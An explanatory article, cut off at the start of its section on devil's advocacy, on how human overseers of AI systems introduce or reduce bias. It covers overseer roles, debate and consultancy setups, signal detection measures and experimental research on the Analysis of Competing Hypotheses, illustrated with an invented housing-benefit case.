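# Which human roles in AI oversight reduce bias and which add it

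## Human roles in AI oversight and how their errors are measured

In human oversight of AI, people deliberately monitor an AI system and step in when its output could do harm. It is a common safeguard in medicine, hiring and other fields where a wrong output can hurt someone, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can miss faulty output and can also add inaccuracies and biases of their own. Bias means systematic error in judgment, including unequal treatment of groups of people.

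Whether human oversight reduces bias or adds it depends largely on the person's role, meaning what they see, when they see it, what they must do and who uses the result. One person can hold several roles. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its mistakes holds two.

### One answer and the people who handle it

In an invented case, a city housing office uses an AI system to assess claims for rent support, which goes to households with a yearly income under 25,000. A cleaner applies, and the system calculates her income as 29,000 and classifies her as ineligible. This is wrong because 6,000 of that was a one-off payment of wages her employer had owed her for years, and the city's rules exclude such payments.

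An *evaluator* reads the claim, the file and the system's answer, then judges whether the answer is right and often states how sure they are. The office may use that judgment to decide whether to release the answer. An AI developer may use thousands of such judgments to train the next model.

An *assigned critic* reads the same material but is told to find what is wrong with it. The critic usually passes objections to someone else, who makes the decision. This is assigned dissent, because the critic has to object whatever they privately think. A colleague who says the cleaner qualifies because they believe it is voicing authentic dissent. The best-known assigned critic is the devil's advocate, a role that groups adopted to guard against agreeing too early.

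A *debate judge* reads a debate between two AI systems, one arguing that the cleaner is eligible and the other that she is not, and decides which side is right, sometimes without access to the file. A *panel member* is one of several people who judge the same answer, separately or after discussion, and whose judgments are combined by vote or average. If the members tend to make errors on the same files (correlated errors), adding a fifth member to a panel of four does little to reduce the panel's errors.

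A *red-teamer* tests the system more than the single answer. After seeing the cleaner's file, they might invent fifty others with back pay, foreign payslips or two employers, find out when the system miscounts, and report the failures to its developers, ideally before they affect real claimants. The *final reviewer* comes last. They see the answer and whatever the others passed on, then sign it, change it or send it back, and only at this stage can the output become a decision about the cleaner's rent.

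### When the system knows more than the overseer

An experienced caseworker can check an income calculation by redoing it. Checking is harder when the person could not have produced the answer themselves. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A caseworker with no training in tax law is using a small-scale version of this when they question a second AI system about the first one's tax calculation.

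*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) sets out step by step a few standard procedures that researchers compare (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots). In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, usually over three rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer, as in the exchange about the cleaner. In a *consultancy*, a single system argues for an answer that the experimenters assigned to it, which is right half the time, while the judge asks questions. The caseworker is therefore as likely to hear a case for paying the cleaner as a case for refusing her. In an *open consultancy*, the system argues for the answer it chose itself. In the cleaner's case, the system concluded that she is ineligible, so the caseworker hears the argument for that answer.

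Assigned and open consultancy set very different baselines for judge accuracy. A judge who always accepts the consultant's argument will be right half the time under assigned consultancy. Under open consultancy, the same judge will be right 80 per cent of the time if the system gets 80 per cent of questions right. Debate can therefore look good merely because it is compared with assigned consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues concede is probably a weak baseline.

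Researchers assigned consultants their answers to simulate a worst case where human feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confirmation Bias* that assigning equal numbers of right and wrong answers also gives an experiment equal power to study both. But people who check a working system usually know that it is right most of the time, and that knowledge can itself bias them. Recchia and colleagues want tests to consider open consultancy as the baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a consultancy in which the model is not forced to argue for false answers. The choice of baseline also matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured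 like a consultancy.

### Bias, scatter and confidence

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, favour or overweight information that fits what one already believes. Having read "not eligible", the caseworker looks through the payslips for high months and stops when one turns up. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little attention to evidence against it. The caseworker signs the refusal even though the employer's letter about the back pay is in the file. *Anchoring* is a pull towards the first figure or answer a person sees. After reading the system's figure of 29,000, the caseworker adds up the payslips and settles on 27,000, while a colleague who never saw that figure arrives at 23,000.

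The three often occur together, but the same remedy does not work equally well for all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among the known interventions, making people commit to an independent judgment before they see the system's recommendation. This directly targets anchoring, but it does less for a caseworker who writes down 23,000, sees the system's figure of 29,000 and concludes that the system must be better at arithmetic.

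All three are systematic, meaning that the errors lean one way, here towards the system's answer. Random errors have no consistent direction. A tired caseworker who misreads a payslip is about as likely to put the income too low as too high. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the textbook model of measurement, in which an observed score is a true score plus error, X = T + E. Finer models split the error by source and include a separate term for how severe each rater is. Averaging over many caseworkers reduces random error but leaves a shared lean unchanged, so ten people who all read "29,000" first will agree on a wrong figure.

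Accuracy is how often a person is right, while calibration is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A caseworker who is 80 per cent sure of every answer from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence ratings don't help identify the wrong answers. Another caseworker may be good at picking out faulty answers but poorly calibrated, being right only 70 per cent of the time when they claim to be 95 per cent sure.

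### Discrimination and threshold

An overseer either accepts an output or flags it. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

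Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, pulls apart two things that both rates mix together. Imagine that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap: some faulty outputs look fine, and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart faulty and sound outputs lie on this scale of suspicion. The *threshold*, written c, is where the reviewer draws the line. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

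d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound, and larger values mean better discrimination. A positive c means reluctance to object and a negative c means readiness to object. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which swaps the two.)

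Suppose the housing office gives one reviewer 200 of the system's answers, 40 of them faulty. The reviewer flags 20 faulty answers and 16 sound ones. The office then tells the same reviewer to act as a critic on a second batch with the same mix, and the reviewer flags 28 faulty answers and 48 sound ones.

| | Ordinary reviewer | Same reviewer as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 40 faulty | 20 (rate 0.50) | 28 (rate 0.70) |
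| False alarms, of 160 sound | 16 (rate 0.10) | 48 (rate 0.30) |
| z(hit rate) | 0 | 0.52 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| Discrimination d′ | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Threshold c | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correct overall, of 200 | 164 (82%) | 140 (70%) |

Under the new instruction, the critic finds eight more faults but is worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones, which a count of faults caught would not show. The critic finds more because the threshold dropped from 0.64 to 0, and a lower threshold also means flagging more sound answers. If the reviewer had kept a d′ of 1.28 and flagged more readily until the hit rate reached 0.70, there would have been about 36 false alarms. The critic raised 48. The 12 extra false alarms come from poorer discrimination, and no additional faults are caught in exchange.

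Compared with the ordinary reviewer, the critic prevents 8 misses and adds 32 false alarms, so using the critic is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for a family that could lose its home. Even then, the office would do better to ask the ordinary reviewer to object more readily, provided the reviewer can still tell real faults from sound decisions equally well.

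Overall accuracy is no substitute for the two measures. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people sorting faces they have seen before from new ones. One gets 84 per cent right and the other 74 per cent, but both have a d′ of about 2, because the second merely says "seen it" too readily. Accuracy can also stay the same when the threshold shifts and only redistributes the errors, which Benk and Miller (2026) call "hidden bias" in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. The same caution applies to AI overseers, since a judge who rejects more may just be more suspicious, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*.

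The measures separate discrimination from threshold cleanly only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for faulty and sound outputs. Graded ratings can test this assumption, but Stanislaw and Todorov caution that yes-or-no judgments cannot. A hit rate of exactly 1 has an infinite z, so analysts adjust extreme rates, for instance by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the totals of faulty and sound outputs. Small samples are a worse problem, because with only 40 faulty answers per batch, chance alone could easily produce a gap like the one between 1.28 and 1.05 in a single reviewer. A real study would need many reviewers or many more faulty answers.

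Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same approach to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The same calculation can also show whether a reviewer treats groups unequally. Suppose a reviewer who checks refusals flags 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones for claimants with local payslips, but 50 and 15 per cent for claimants with foreign payslips. Discrimination, the ability to tell wrong refusals from right ones, is nearly identical for the two groups, at about 1.05 and 1.04. But c is 0 for the local group and 0.52 for the foreign one, which means the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting on behalf of people with foreign payslips.

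Measuring an overseer's errors requires knowing which outputs are faulty. This is easy to establish for an income sum but often hard for fairness, and people who disagree about which outputs are unfair will also disagree about the overseer's hit rate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a system for selecting job candidates whose provider sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer has to accept that standard as the truth.

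### What to compare a role with

Whether a role does any good is a question about differences, and three comparisons answer most of it.

A fair test of a role compares people in it with the same people without it, on the same kind of outputs and with the same amount of time. If the office picks its sharpest caseworkers as critics, or gives critics an extra hour, a better result may have nothing to do with the role. Random assignment solves the selection problem. The comparison should cover both d′ and c, for the reasons given in the worked example.

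The next step is to compare the result with *simple deference*, which means accepting every answer the system gives. In the example, deference is right on 160 of 200 answers, or 80 per cent. The ordinary reviewer is right on 82 per cent. The critic is right on 70 per cent, which is worse than deference unless a missed fault counts at least 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

Peh and colleagues, whose subject is how to test people who work with AI, have a name for what a person scores by passing on the system's output: the AI floor. In their model a person who can do the human part of a task succeeds, and one who cannot falls back on the floor, so that

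success rate = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of doing the human part.

With a floor of 0.80, someone who can do the human part a quarter of the time scores 0.85, and most of that score comes from the machine. A high floor also makes the person's ability hard to measure. Peh and colleagues derive that the floor multiplies the information a test item gives about that ability by 1 − floor/success rate. Here, each item gives about 6 per cent of the information it would give without the AI, so a study of people overseeing a very accurate system needs a great many cases.

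Outscoring both the unaided person and the AI system doesn't prove that a human overseer can spot the system's errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and defer to the system otherwise. This can achieve the higher score without any skill at spotting errors, but it stops providing meaningful oversight as systems grow more capable.

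The last measure is *whether the final decision changed* for the better. A critic may spot the cleaner's back pay and record it in a note that the final reviewer never opens. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention depends on the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to act, and on whether a workable intervention exists. The batch has to contain known faults, because otherwise unchanged decisions might only mean that the system made no mistakes that week.

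In *ritual oversight*, people carry out the steps, but the decisions are the same as they would have been without oversight. They may detect nothing that would otherwise have been missed, defer to the system, or find a fault that nobody acts on. A role that lowers discrimination and makes decisions worse is harmful rather than ritual, and calls for a different response.

The word "ritual" has a history in the study of auditing. Power's *The Audit Society*, subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, examined the spread of checking in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Writing on AI uses similar terms. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, contrasts ceremonial sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human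 oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Both descriptions concern what reviewers do or can do. A definition based on results is stricter, because a reviewer can question the evidence thoroughly and still change nothing. It is closer to the standard of the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), which counts oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

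The stricter standard takes more resources to apply. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast simple checklists, which may not work, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A less demanding, partial check is to audit a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. The housing office could give fifty signed refusals to a caseworker who has not seen the system's answers, and count how many the caseworker would have paid.

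## Working through a fixed analytic procedure

An organisation that distrusts its evaluators' judgment can require them to follow a fixed written procedure as they weigh the evidence and reach a verdict. Intelligence agencies have tried this on a large scale with *structured analytic techniques*, which are meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The best-known technique that has been tested in experiments is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst scores each item of evidence against each possible explanation.

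### Why intelligence agencies adopted fixed procedures

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. He thought that analysts tended to hold on to a favourite explanation even after the evidence for it fell away. For years his method was an optional technique for analysts.

That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many people blamed partly on failures of intelligence. US analysts had committed early to the conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some of the key evidence came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on Iraq's biological weapons programme (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the mistake.

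The US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work, and Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms. Analysts now learn dozens of these techniques, including devil's advocacy. The US government's 2009 handbook described analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as highly effective for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. Many of the people who taught these methods thought that even an imperfect procedure had to be better than unaided intuition.

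### The eight steps of ACH

A caseworker at the housing office could use ACH to check the system's finding that the cleaner earns too much for rent support:

1. List all the hypotheses, so that exactly one of them must be true. Her countable income is over the limit; or it is under the limit because the back pay doesn't count; or it is under the limit for some other reason, such as a payslip entered twice.
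2. List the relevant evidence, such as the payslips, the bank statements and the employer's letter.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), finishing one row before starting the next.
4. Take out evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. For each hypothesis, add up the negative ratings only. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
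6. Check whether the conclusion would survive a different reading of a few critical items, for instance if the employer's letter were a forgery.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the other hypotheses are.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine it, such as next month's payslip.

Working through the matrix row by row makes the analyst compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis, including the ones they don't believe. The matrix also records these comparisons, so the analyst doesn't have to remember them all. The rule about negative ratings comes from Heuer's view, borrowed from the philosophy of science, that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but never confirm it.

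### How the score can pick the wrong hypothesis

Take five items of evidence and two hypotheses, with these ratings:

| Evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| ACH score (negative ratings only) | −2 | −1 |

ACH prefers B. Four items fit A very well and hardly any evidence speaks for B, but none of that support enters the total.

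Ignoring supporting evidence makes sense for a universal claim like "all swans are white", because one black swan refutes it and no number of white ones can prove it. Intelligence questions are rarely like that. Hardly any single observation could rule out that a country is building a nuclear weapon, just as one high payslip doesn't settle the cleaner's yearly income. When no item is decisive, it is sensible to weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis.

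Bayes' rule does this. It starts with the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each item, which is how much likelier that item is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, four items are each three times likelier under A, and the fifth is three times likelier under B. The odds become

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 27 to 1 in favour of A,

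or a probability of about 96 per cent.

An analyst can prevent ACH's error here by rating B at −1 on each of the first four items, because they are less likely under B. B's total is then at least −5, and A wins. But a finding with a 90 per cent chance of turning up under A and a 30 per cent chance under B isn't *inconsistent* with B in the ordinary sense, and Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH never defines consistency.

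The strength of a rating is just as loosely defined, so analysts who read the evidence the same way can reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. One who rates all three items against B at −2 gets −6 for B and prefers A. One who gives −2 to only two of them gets −5, a tie. One who saves −2 for extreme cases gets −3 and prefers B.

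ACH also has no step for overlapping evidence or for *base rates*, meaning how common each hypothesis is before anyone looks at the evidence. The 27 to 1 odds above hold only if the items are independent. If the first four were copies of a single report, they would count once and the odds would be even. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

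### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A flawed rule might still help in practice if unaided analysts do worse. Researchers tested this with 50 analysts on a training course at a British intelligence organisation. Most were fairly new, with 14 months of experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it on a test problem. The other 25 could tackle the problem however they liked, and learned ACH afterwards. The team's 2018 paper reported the analysts' probability judgments, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined their written working. Both papers describe the same 50 people, so they count as one experiment.

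The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population. The analysts knew how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, and which of those traits the man had. In the story he had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying. Bayes' rule, with the traits treated as independent, gives Conda a 46 per cent chance, Dengo 31, Bango 15 and Acanda 8.

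| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits (mean) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used base rates | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
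| Average gap between their probabilities and the Bayesian ones | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst wrote down enough to judge.)

ACH made people much better at judging which traits were informative, but it didn't improve their answers. Both groups got only about a third of the choices right, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. Among the analysts without a set technique, those who judged the traits better also gave more accurate probabilities (a correlation of −0.42 between skill and error). Among the ACH users, this link almost vanished (−0.10). The researchers hadn't predicted this and want someone to replicate it. They suspect that working through the evidence row by row helps analysts judge each item but leaves them with only a crude sum for combining the items.

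The crude sum can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 5 of the 25 ACH users relied on it. Nineteen counted supporting as well as contradicting evidence, as most of the other group did, although they had been trained to ignore the support. The experiment therefore tests ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and is weaker evidence about ACH followed exactly. This is arguably the more useful test for an agency deciding whether to run the course.

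Neglecting base rates did particular harm on this problem because the traits support Acanda and Conda almost equally. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population isolates the effect of the traits, which is about 1.6 for Acanda and 1.5 for Conda. Conda is the better answer because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda, and a matrix of traits and tribes leaves out that difference.

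There was also little confirmation bias to reduce. Nearly everyone in both groups considered all four tribes, and only one ACH user and four people in the other group relied only on supporting evidence.

The experiment had too few participants to show that ACH is harmless or useless. The difference between 9 of 25 and 8 of 24 is compatible with a true gain or loss of 20 percentage points. The larger errors and inflated sums in the ACH group could also be due to chance. The 2018 paper's conclusion that ACH can impede good assessments is stronger than these two differences support. The evidence on base rates and on the usefulness of traits is firmer, since gaps that large would rarely arise by chance.

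### Correcting the numbers afterwards

In both groups the four probabilities added up to far more than 100 per cent. The researchers corrected this afterwards by replacing each analyst's numbers with the nearest set that adds up to 100. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent add up to 120, so they become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected numbers of all 50 reduced the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original. Groups of three were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging.

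These gains required no training, but answers that require no analysis would have been about as accurate. Assigning 25 per cent to each tribe would have produced an error of about 0.14, slightly lower than that of the corrected individual analysts. Using the tribes' population shares would have produced an error of about 0.10, nearly as low as that of all 50 analysts combined.

The correction mainly removes the analysts' shared tendency to give numbers that are too high. It never reverses the order in which an analyst ranks the tribes, so it can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. Averaging the analysts' judgments, however, moved the combined ranking closer to the correct one as the groups grew. Averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking, although it reduced the average error about as much.

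### Larger files and vaguer evidence

Twelve traits fit on a page, but ACH is supposed to help most when there is too much evidence to keep in mind. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) used 60 items of evidence about the unexplained 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. (Later work often cites this experiment as Lehner and colleagues, 2008, after its republication.) Of the 24 participants, all employees of a research company, half used ACH. The evidence arrived in four rounds, and after each one participants divided 100 points among three explanations. The measure of bias was the correlation between how much someone favoured an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it.

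Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, that correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those who had, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So ACH seemed to help beginners and do nothing for experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with. But each of these four figures comes from five or seven people. ACH users also rated the evidence as it came in, while the others rated everything at the end, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of timing.

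Cheikes and colleagues also found that when people without ACH misread neutral evidence, they usually took it as support for some explanation (61 of 78 times). ACH users took it as support about half the time (53 of 101) and as evidence against an explanation the rest of the time, but they misread neutral evidence no less often. It is impossible to say whether they came closer to the truth, since nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

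Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the case of Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it doesn't rule one out.

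Karvetski and Mandel ran the largest of these tests of ACH, online, with 227 Canadian graduates. They also used evidence closer to the vague kind that analysts really get. Participants judged whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and reports from two informants, graded for reliability on a scale that NATO uses. Each participant had said beforehand what probability they attached to these labels, so the researchers could work out what that person should have concluded from those probabilities.

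For example, one person might take "likely" to mean 75 per cent, and expect a weak informant to be right 55 per cent of the time and an excellent one 95 per cent of the time. The check indicates that the suspect is likely a street artist. The weak informant agrees, which raises the probability of "street artist" from 75 to 79 per cent. The excellent informant then says "gang member", which lowers it to 16 per cent.

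Both groups fell well short of this standard, staying much too close to 50–50, and ACH did not bring people closer to it. It may have made them slightly less reliable. When participants saw the same case with the two labels swapped, ACH users' probabilities shifted by 0.22 on average and the other group's by 0.18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. In the matrix, evidence that a participant considered no more informative than a coin toss still got about a third of the weight of conclusive evidence. The experiment measured whether people's judgments were consistent, which tends to go with accuracy but is not the same thing.

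Swapping the rows and columns of the standard Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix may reduce confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in three layouts. People who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to pick the hypothesis that looked best on supporting evidence alone. Plain text showed no such advantage, and neither did the standard layout, with evidence in rows and hypotheses in columns, which Heuer had prescribed to counter confirmation bias.

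In a second study, the same team gave four problems to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence. The other 15 per cent (nine people) relied only on evidence against a hypothesis, as in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of the nine did. The numbers are small, and the study didn't assign anyone to a strategy, so it can't show that relying only on evidence against a hypothesis makes people insensitive to credibility.

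Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) outside intelligence analysis, with 191 law students who had to investigate a suspect (summarised in Dhami et al., 2024). Students with and without ACH were equally willing to look for evidence that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of those trained in ACH used its matrix.

The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six experiments, reported in seven articles, which together showed little or no overall benefit and possible harm. It advises agencies not to make ACH compulsory. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, co-wrote this review, both papers on the 50 analysts and the experiment with 227 graduates, so the review's conclusion depends heavily on one research group. But Whitesmith's experiment and the one on the law students support the same conclusion.

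### Training people to recognise bias

Training can also target a bias directly, without prescribing how people work. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a single session of about 40 minutes on more than half of one European country's national risk analysts, who estimate the danger of floods, pandemics or war. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, then worked through a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before and after the session, they answered questions that measured whether they tested a hypothesis by looking only for confirming evidence. The researchers analysed results from 56 analysts and 116 master's students.

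Bias scores fell in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, but even after training they gave the biased answer to at least a third of the questions on average.

All participants received the training, so there was no untrained comparison group. Half took the two questionnaires in the opposite order, which rules out an easier second questionnaire as the explanation for the improvement. But participants may also have improved because they had seen the same type of question an hour earlier, or because the lecture on confirmation bias made it obvious which answers the researchers wanted. They took the second questionnaire directly after the training, and nobody checked whether the analysts' forecasts improved.

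Some evidence suggests that such effects can last. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues in which a video game that gave players feedback on their own biases reduced those biases for at least two months. They also recommend a much simpler instruction from a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, which asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence against their view.

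### The case for structured techniques

ACH has also had favourable reviews. Stephen Coulthart assessed 12 of the main structured techniques in 2017 and judged that ACH was effective and had credible evidence behind it. His review came before the 50-analyst experiment and the later tests, when the evidence consisted largely of studies with a few dozen people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, had found significant advantages over less formal approaches in an older experiment. But as Cheikes and colleagues describe the same experiment, ACH helped analysts solve only one of two problems.

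A better argument for ACH is that it leaves a record. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method especially for controversial issues, where analysts want to leave "an audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. Unlike an intuitive verdict, this record lets a supervisor see that someone rated the employer's letter at 0 and ask why.

The record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst decided. In the 50-analyst experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence. Those matrices would have misled an auditor about the analysts' reasoning, though the auditor could have noticed the mismatch and asked about it. No experiment here tested whether having a second person read the matrix catches more errors, which is the intended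 benefit of an audit trail.

Defenders can also blame ACH's rigid rules rather than structure itself. Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues developed a more flexible technique, which has no matrix and allows analysts to count supporting evidence when they rank the hypotheses. This removes the scoring flaw, but any success of the flexible version would not support ACH, because it drops two of ACH's central features.

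The tests were also artificial, since real analysts don't get exact percentages, a complete list of suspects or a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help on a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a messy one. But ACH is partly an aid to memory, and people with 12 traits in front of them have little to forget, so it might still help when there is more to keep track of. The experiment with 60 items had no right answer to compare with, and the 227 graduates had only three items per case. It is still unknown whether ACH improves accuracy when there are hundreds of documents, though the agencies that make ACH compulsory should be the ones to produce the evidence.

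### From the matrix to the rubric

People who evaluate AI models often use a checklist or a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. None of these experiments tested one, so anything they suggest about rubrics is inference. The findings might carry over, because a meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects* found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of evidence affects intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. But the analysts were weighing raw evidence, while a model's evaluator usually sees a finished, fluent answer, which may lead to automation bias.

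The scoring flaw carries over most directly because it is arithmetic. A rubric that only subtracts points for faults works like ACH's negative ratings. Suppose the housing office compares two AI-written letters explaining a refusal. One gives the four facts the claimant needs but gets a date wrong. The other wins because it is too vague to contain more than a trivial slip. Counting faults is a reasonable way to stop bad letters from going out, but a poor way to choose the better letter or to train a model to write good ones.

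The results from the 50 analysts also suggest that an office should judge a rubric by the final verdicts rather than by how well people fill in the boxes. By the second standard, ACH would have looked very successful, at 0.68 against 0.17. If people are better at rating single items than at combining them, it may make sense to have people rate the items and a formula with tested weights compute the total, though none of these experiments tested this.

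Terms such as "minor error" and "major error" need worked examples, or two evaluators who agree about an answer will score it differently, as the analysts did when they used −2 in different ways. A rubric without a line for base rates may lead evaluators to neglect them, as ACH seems to have done with analysts. The housing office could state how often the system gets claims with back pay wrong. But a caseworker who reads that the system is nearly always right on some other type of claim may stop checking those claims.

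The experiments don't establish how a checklist affects discrimination or threshold. Most gave each person only one problem, which is too few to calculate either. A list of possible faults could improve a caseworker's discrimination or merely lower their threshold.

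## Arguing against the group on assignment

A checklist or matrix guides one person's reasoning, but when several people judge an output together, an organisation can also order one of them to disagree. This practice comes from the Catholic Church, which began appointing a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says the Church dropped the post in 1983 but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. The Church had replaced assigned dissent with authentic dissent. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects, though nobody can check, that the criticism still led to better scrutiny.

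Management researchers distinguish devil's advocacy from *dialectical inquiry*. A devil's advocate attacks the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also proposes a rival plan, and the group debates both. At the housing office, a devil's advocate would argue that refusing the cleaner's claim for rent support is a mistake. Under dialectical inquiry, they would also have to defend a different finding, for instance that her countable income is 23,000.

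### What an appointed objector is for

Suppose four caseworkers meet to decide whether to send out the system's refusal. One of them has doubts but keeps quiet, because objecting holds up the meeting and may annoy the team leader. If the leader makes this person devil's advocate, objecting no longer counts against them, since everyone knows it is their job.

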